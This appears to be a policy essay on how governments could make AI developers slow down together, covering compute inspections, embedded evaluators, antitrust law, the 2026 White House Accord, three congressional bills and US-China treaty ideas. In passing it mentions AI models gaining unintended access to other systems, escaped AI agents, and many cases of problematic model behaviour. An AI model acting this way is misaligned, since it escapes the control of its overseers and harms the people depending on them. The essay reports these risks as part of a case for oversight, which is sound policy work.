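A developer that promises to slow down still has to worry about rivals that promised nothing. A rule that binds every developer removes that worry, as long as somebody can check that they all obey. Similarly, many professional ice hockey players in the 1970s wanted everyone to wear a helmet, but few wore one, because a player who did so alone saw a little less and risked looking timid. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this problem in 1973. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players, so everyone wore one once the older players had retired.

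The "someone else will build it" argument depends on a less careful rival being free to go ahead, so it would not hold under a rule that bound every developer. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless has more reason than anyone to want such a rule.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss some of it. In Abraham and colleagues' example of a prisoner's dilemma, a country gets a payoff of 60 if both countries keep to the baseline pace, 74 if it accelerates alone and 50 if both accelerate. Suppose they agree to keep to the baseline, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to accelerate too. The average payoff from cheating is then 74(1 − *d*) + 50*d* = 74 − 24*d*, which is less than the 60 from keeping the agreement if *d* is above about 58%.

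The rule has to cover every developer that could reach AGI while the others waited, but it doesn't have to cover the whole world. For now, those developers are probably a small number of American and Chinese companies. The list will grow as AGI becomes cheaper to build.

### What inspectors can observe

Inspectors can monitor chips more easily than ideas. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. The type of chip used to train the leading models of 2024 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 of these chips about three months, using as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.

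| Evidence | What it can reveal | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and registers | Who has enough chips for a large training run | Smuggled chips and chips from unmonitored factories |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large data centres | Many small sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Records of training runs | How much computation each model used | False records, and progress that needs no large run |
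| Reports from staff | Secret projects and ignored warnings | Projects that involve very few people |

Somebody with 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years for the same run. But if the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, then after three years those chips could produce the same result in about six months. Inspectors would therefore have to find smaller and smaller stockpiles. They also can't confiscate a better algorithm, because a researcher can memorize it.

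Keeping track of chips is already difficult. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of any diversion, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). He had earlier told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a claim Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed.

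Large secret projects are vulnerable to leaks. If each of 500 people has a 0.5% chance of reporting a project in a given year, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. With 50 people, the chance falls to 22%. As AI agents take over more of the research, a government or company could run a secret project with fewer people who might object to it.

Governments may also refuse inspections for fear of spies. The United States and the Soviet Union partly solved this problem in their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked what left the gates without having free access to the factories. Inspectors could similarly check the chips entering a data centre and the electricity it uses, but they would find it harder to check what leaves, because someone can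 send a finished model over a cable.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. She can read internal test results, follow the discussion about whether a model is ready, and compare the list of training runs with the chips' own records. If a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 95% of their time, the other 5% is 150,000 chip-days a month. A training run of 10²⁶ operations hidden in that gap would take about 19 months.

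Outside researchers usually arrive at AI companies only after something has gone wrong. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing resident examiners in these companies, as banks and nuclear power plants already do. It also points out that the Pentagon stations staff inside its contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens.

Anthropic has voluntarily invited evaluators, but a company that does so can also restrict what they see or ask them to leave. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls truly independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and argues that only legislation can require every company to accept them.

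Examiners can also see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings about it, around three times as many as at similar banks. Evaluators at an AI company would need a quick way to reach someone with the power to intervene, and that person would need to understand what the evaluators reported.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requiring models to be tested before release restrains developers only as far as the responsible agency can keep up. If that agency, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had too few staff, it could delay every model or approve models it hadn't properly examined. The institute suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more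 independent than a new industry of private assessors.

### When competitors may agree

American companies can't simply agree to slow down, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of agreements to produce less.

A concern for safety may not protect an agreement among developers from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, because the law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

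Courts have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. AI companies that agreed to slow down would also be rivals holding back a technology, even if their aim was to protect the public.

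Companies have more freedom to share safety research, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law. If Congress sets the pace, each company obeys the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Congress could also exempt some safety agreements from antitrust law, which would allow willing companies to coordinate but wouldn't bind a company that refused to join.

### The White House Accord

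On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to voluntary standards, including independent audits and protection against models gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

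Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) summarises its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In December, the administration's AI task force met six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

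These deadlines could produce useful information about the six companies, but the Accord can't force any of them to stop or slow down. It also leaves them to hire their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent audits.

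The government may already have more control than the Accord gives it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the administration's framework for the most capable models. The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it. The center argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, officials may be able to hold back a release, but the public can't check what standard they apply or whether they apply it to every developer.

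### Three bills and Amodei's five principles

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most capable AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which applied to any developer that had trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce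 secretary.

The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding of danger. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

Under the July version, the secretary could therefore stop even a small developer, but only developers with the highest revenue would need a permanent verifier. A company with no revenue could spend billions on superintelligence and avoid both the verifier and the annual audit required of middle-tier companies. The summary describes a power to raise the thresholds but none to lower them, although better algorithms will let developers do more with less computation. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

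Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations for testing. Licensing releases gives the government firm control over what customers can use, but it may not restrain a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and to keep enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, and the first to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement.

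Inputs such as chips would be easier to limit than capabilities, because developers still have no agreed way to compare their models' progress. The bill would give the government emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would have a serious delay of 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies could continue without most of its requirements until September 2028.

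Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in November:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the most advanced development

He wants the federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can add to, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause carelessly. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

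Amodei's company, Anthropic, had recently been circulating a weaker bill in Congress, a draft of which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. Legislators therefore have good reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports as well as by its principles.

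| Measure | Which developers | Can it stop one? | Can it slow them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | No legal power | No |
| FRONTIER | Those above its size thresholds | Yes, if a model is dangerous enough | No general speed limit |
| MONITOR | Those releasing advanced models in the US | Yes, by refusing a licence | Only by delaying approvals |
| SAFE AI | Frontier developers under US law | Yes, including by emergency order | Yes, through limits on growth or inputs |
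| Amodei's principles | Those under a future US law | Depends on the powers in the final bill | Yes, in principle |

### If only the United States slows down

American law could restrict the sale of a Chinese model in the United States, but it couldn't stop a company in China from training one. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a law halves their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. After a year, the Americans would have made six months less progress than they otherwise would have, and the Chinese would have caught up. A country that slows down alone can therefore use up its lead, but after that it has to speed up or fall behind.

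Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz. He also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, including the Chip Security Act. The version introduced in 2025 would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The same technology could help inspectors enforce an agreement with China, though Chinese officials may have little interest in a joint slowdown while the United States is also trying to deny them chips.

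In September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline is a much smaller first step than a binding agreement. It can't slow any developer down, but it could prevent one government from mistaking the other's escaped AI agents for a deliberate attack.

The governments would have to decide which incidents to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models. If each government reported every incident, the other might miss an important one.

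### A treaty and the danger of breakout

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would restrict both countries far more. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of FRONTIER's threshold, and monitored those above 10²². Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The treaty would also ban research that advanced the development of superintelligence or made violations of the treaty harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI. MIRI admits that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

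Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would probably fail because each side would be too tempted to break it. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a government that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Each side would therefore also fear that the other was about to break the agreement, which would give it another reason to break it first.

How quickly a country could break out depends on how many chips the agreement leaves in place. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train. A government would need about eight years to train it with 10,000 diverted chips of the kind described earlier, but only 29 days with a million. An agreement that stopped training but left millions of chips running existing models would therefore give inspectors very little time to act, unless they could see immediately what the chips were doing.

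The main reply is that governments that fear a race enough are in a stag hunt, where each does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, as long as it trusts the other to hold back. The main job of inspectors is then to reassure each side, and punishment matters less. A secret project would also be especially dangerous to the government running it, because it could draw on fewer safety researchers and no outside evaluators.

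This reply is strong against someone who thinks both governments see the danger but will race anyway. It is weaker if one government thinks the danger is small. Restraint could also become less stable as safety research succeeds. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of catastrophe falls below 10%. Governments that kept an agreement while AGI looked terrifying could therefore break it once AGI seemed safe enough to use.

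### Sharing the benefits and threatening sabotage

Sharing the benefits of AGI would reduce that temptation. In Abraham and colleagues' example, the first country to build AGI gets 100 and the second gets 20, so a country gains 0.3 × 80 = 24 by accelerating alone, more than the 10 that each country loses if either accelerates. If the first had to give the second 25, they would get 75 and 45. The gain from accelerating alone would fall to 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is less than 10, so neither country would want to accelerate if it expected the other to hold back. Countries that held back would also have less to fear from coming second.

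Aschenbrenner himself supports a version of this, modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Once the United States and its allies had a commanding lead, they would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack with it. In return, other countries would give up their own projects.

But a country with superintelligence might be able to break its promise to share without consequences. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have theirs. The promise would be more credible if sharing began before anyone had won the race, for instance with joint ownership of the data centres. Joint ownership would also make it harder for one partner to race in secret.

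*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on deterrence. They argue that rivals would sabotage a state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, starting with cyberattacks and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A government wouldn't have to trust its rivals to hold back if it could disable their projects.

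Sabotage is more plausible as a punishment for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one. Deterrence still depends on seeing what rivals are doing. A government can't sabotage a project it hasn't noticed, and it could start a war by mistaking an ordinary data centre for a threat. The two sides would also need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, which is a large part of what a treaty would have to define.

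### What binding rules could cost

A rule strong enough to stop every developer gives whoever enforces it a great deal of power. Officials could refuse a licence to a company that had offended the president, or block everyone else's AGI while the government built its own. The July version of FRONTIER addressed the first danger by letting a developer challenge an order, first at an expedited hearing where the secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. It did less about the second danger, because its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity.

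Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A $20 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue from a company that earns $5 billion, but 40% from one that earns $50 million. Exempting smaller companies reduces this burden, but a dangerous newcomer could be exempt too. A speed limit that lets every company improve its AI by the same amount each year would keep the leader in the lead. A fixed ceiling would let the others catch up, but more developers would then be ready to race if the ceiling were lifted.

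Strict limits could also halt useful AI. MIRI's ceiling would allow narrow systems like AlphaFold, but it would prevent companies from training another general model as large as GPT-4. People who might have benefited from a better medical model would lose out, even if existing AI remained available. SAFE's more flexible limits could preserve more of these benefits, but regulators would have to set them well while knowing much less about the technology than the companies they regulated.

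### Which objections the rules would meet

People who object to the pace because competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone would get most of what they want from a law like SAFE, if China also agreed to slow down. Amodei's case for pacing is of this kind. SAFE would also partly satisfy Aguirre, because it would make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to other people. But it wouldn't prohibit the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that he objects to.

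Bengio objects to how companies train their agents, and the companies could pass every test in these bills without changing their training method. The Statement on Superintelligence also calls for more than these bills offer, since under them an official could approve a superintelligent system without a scientific consensus or strong public support. Satisfying Yudkowsky and Soares would require something like MIRI's treaty.

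People who distrust a particular builder might be worse off under a licensing system. If Anthropic met every requirement, the government would in effect certify a company that the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* wanted people to reject. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal, so they would gain little from a law that made AGI safer to pursue.
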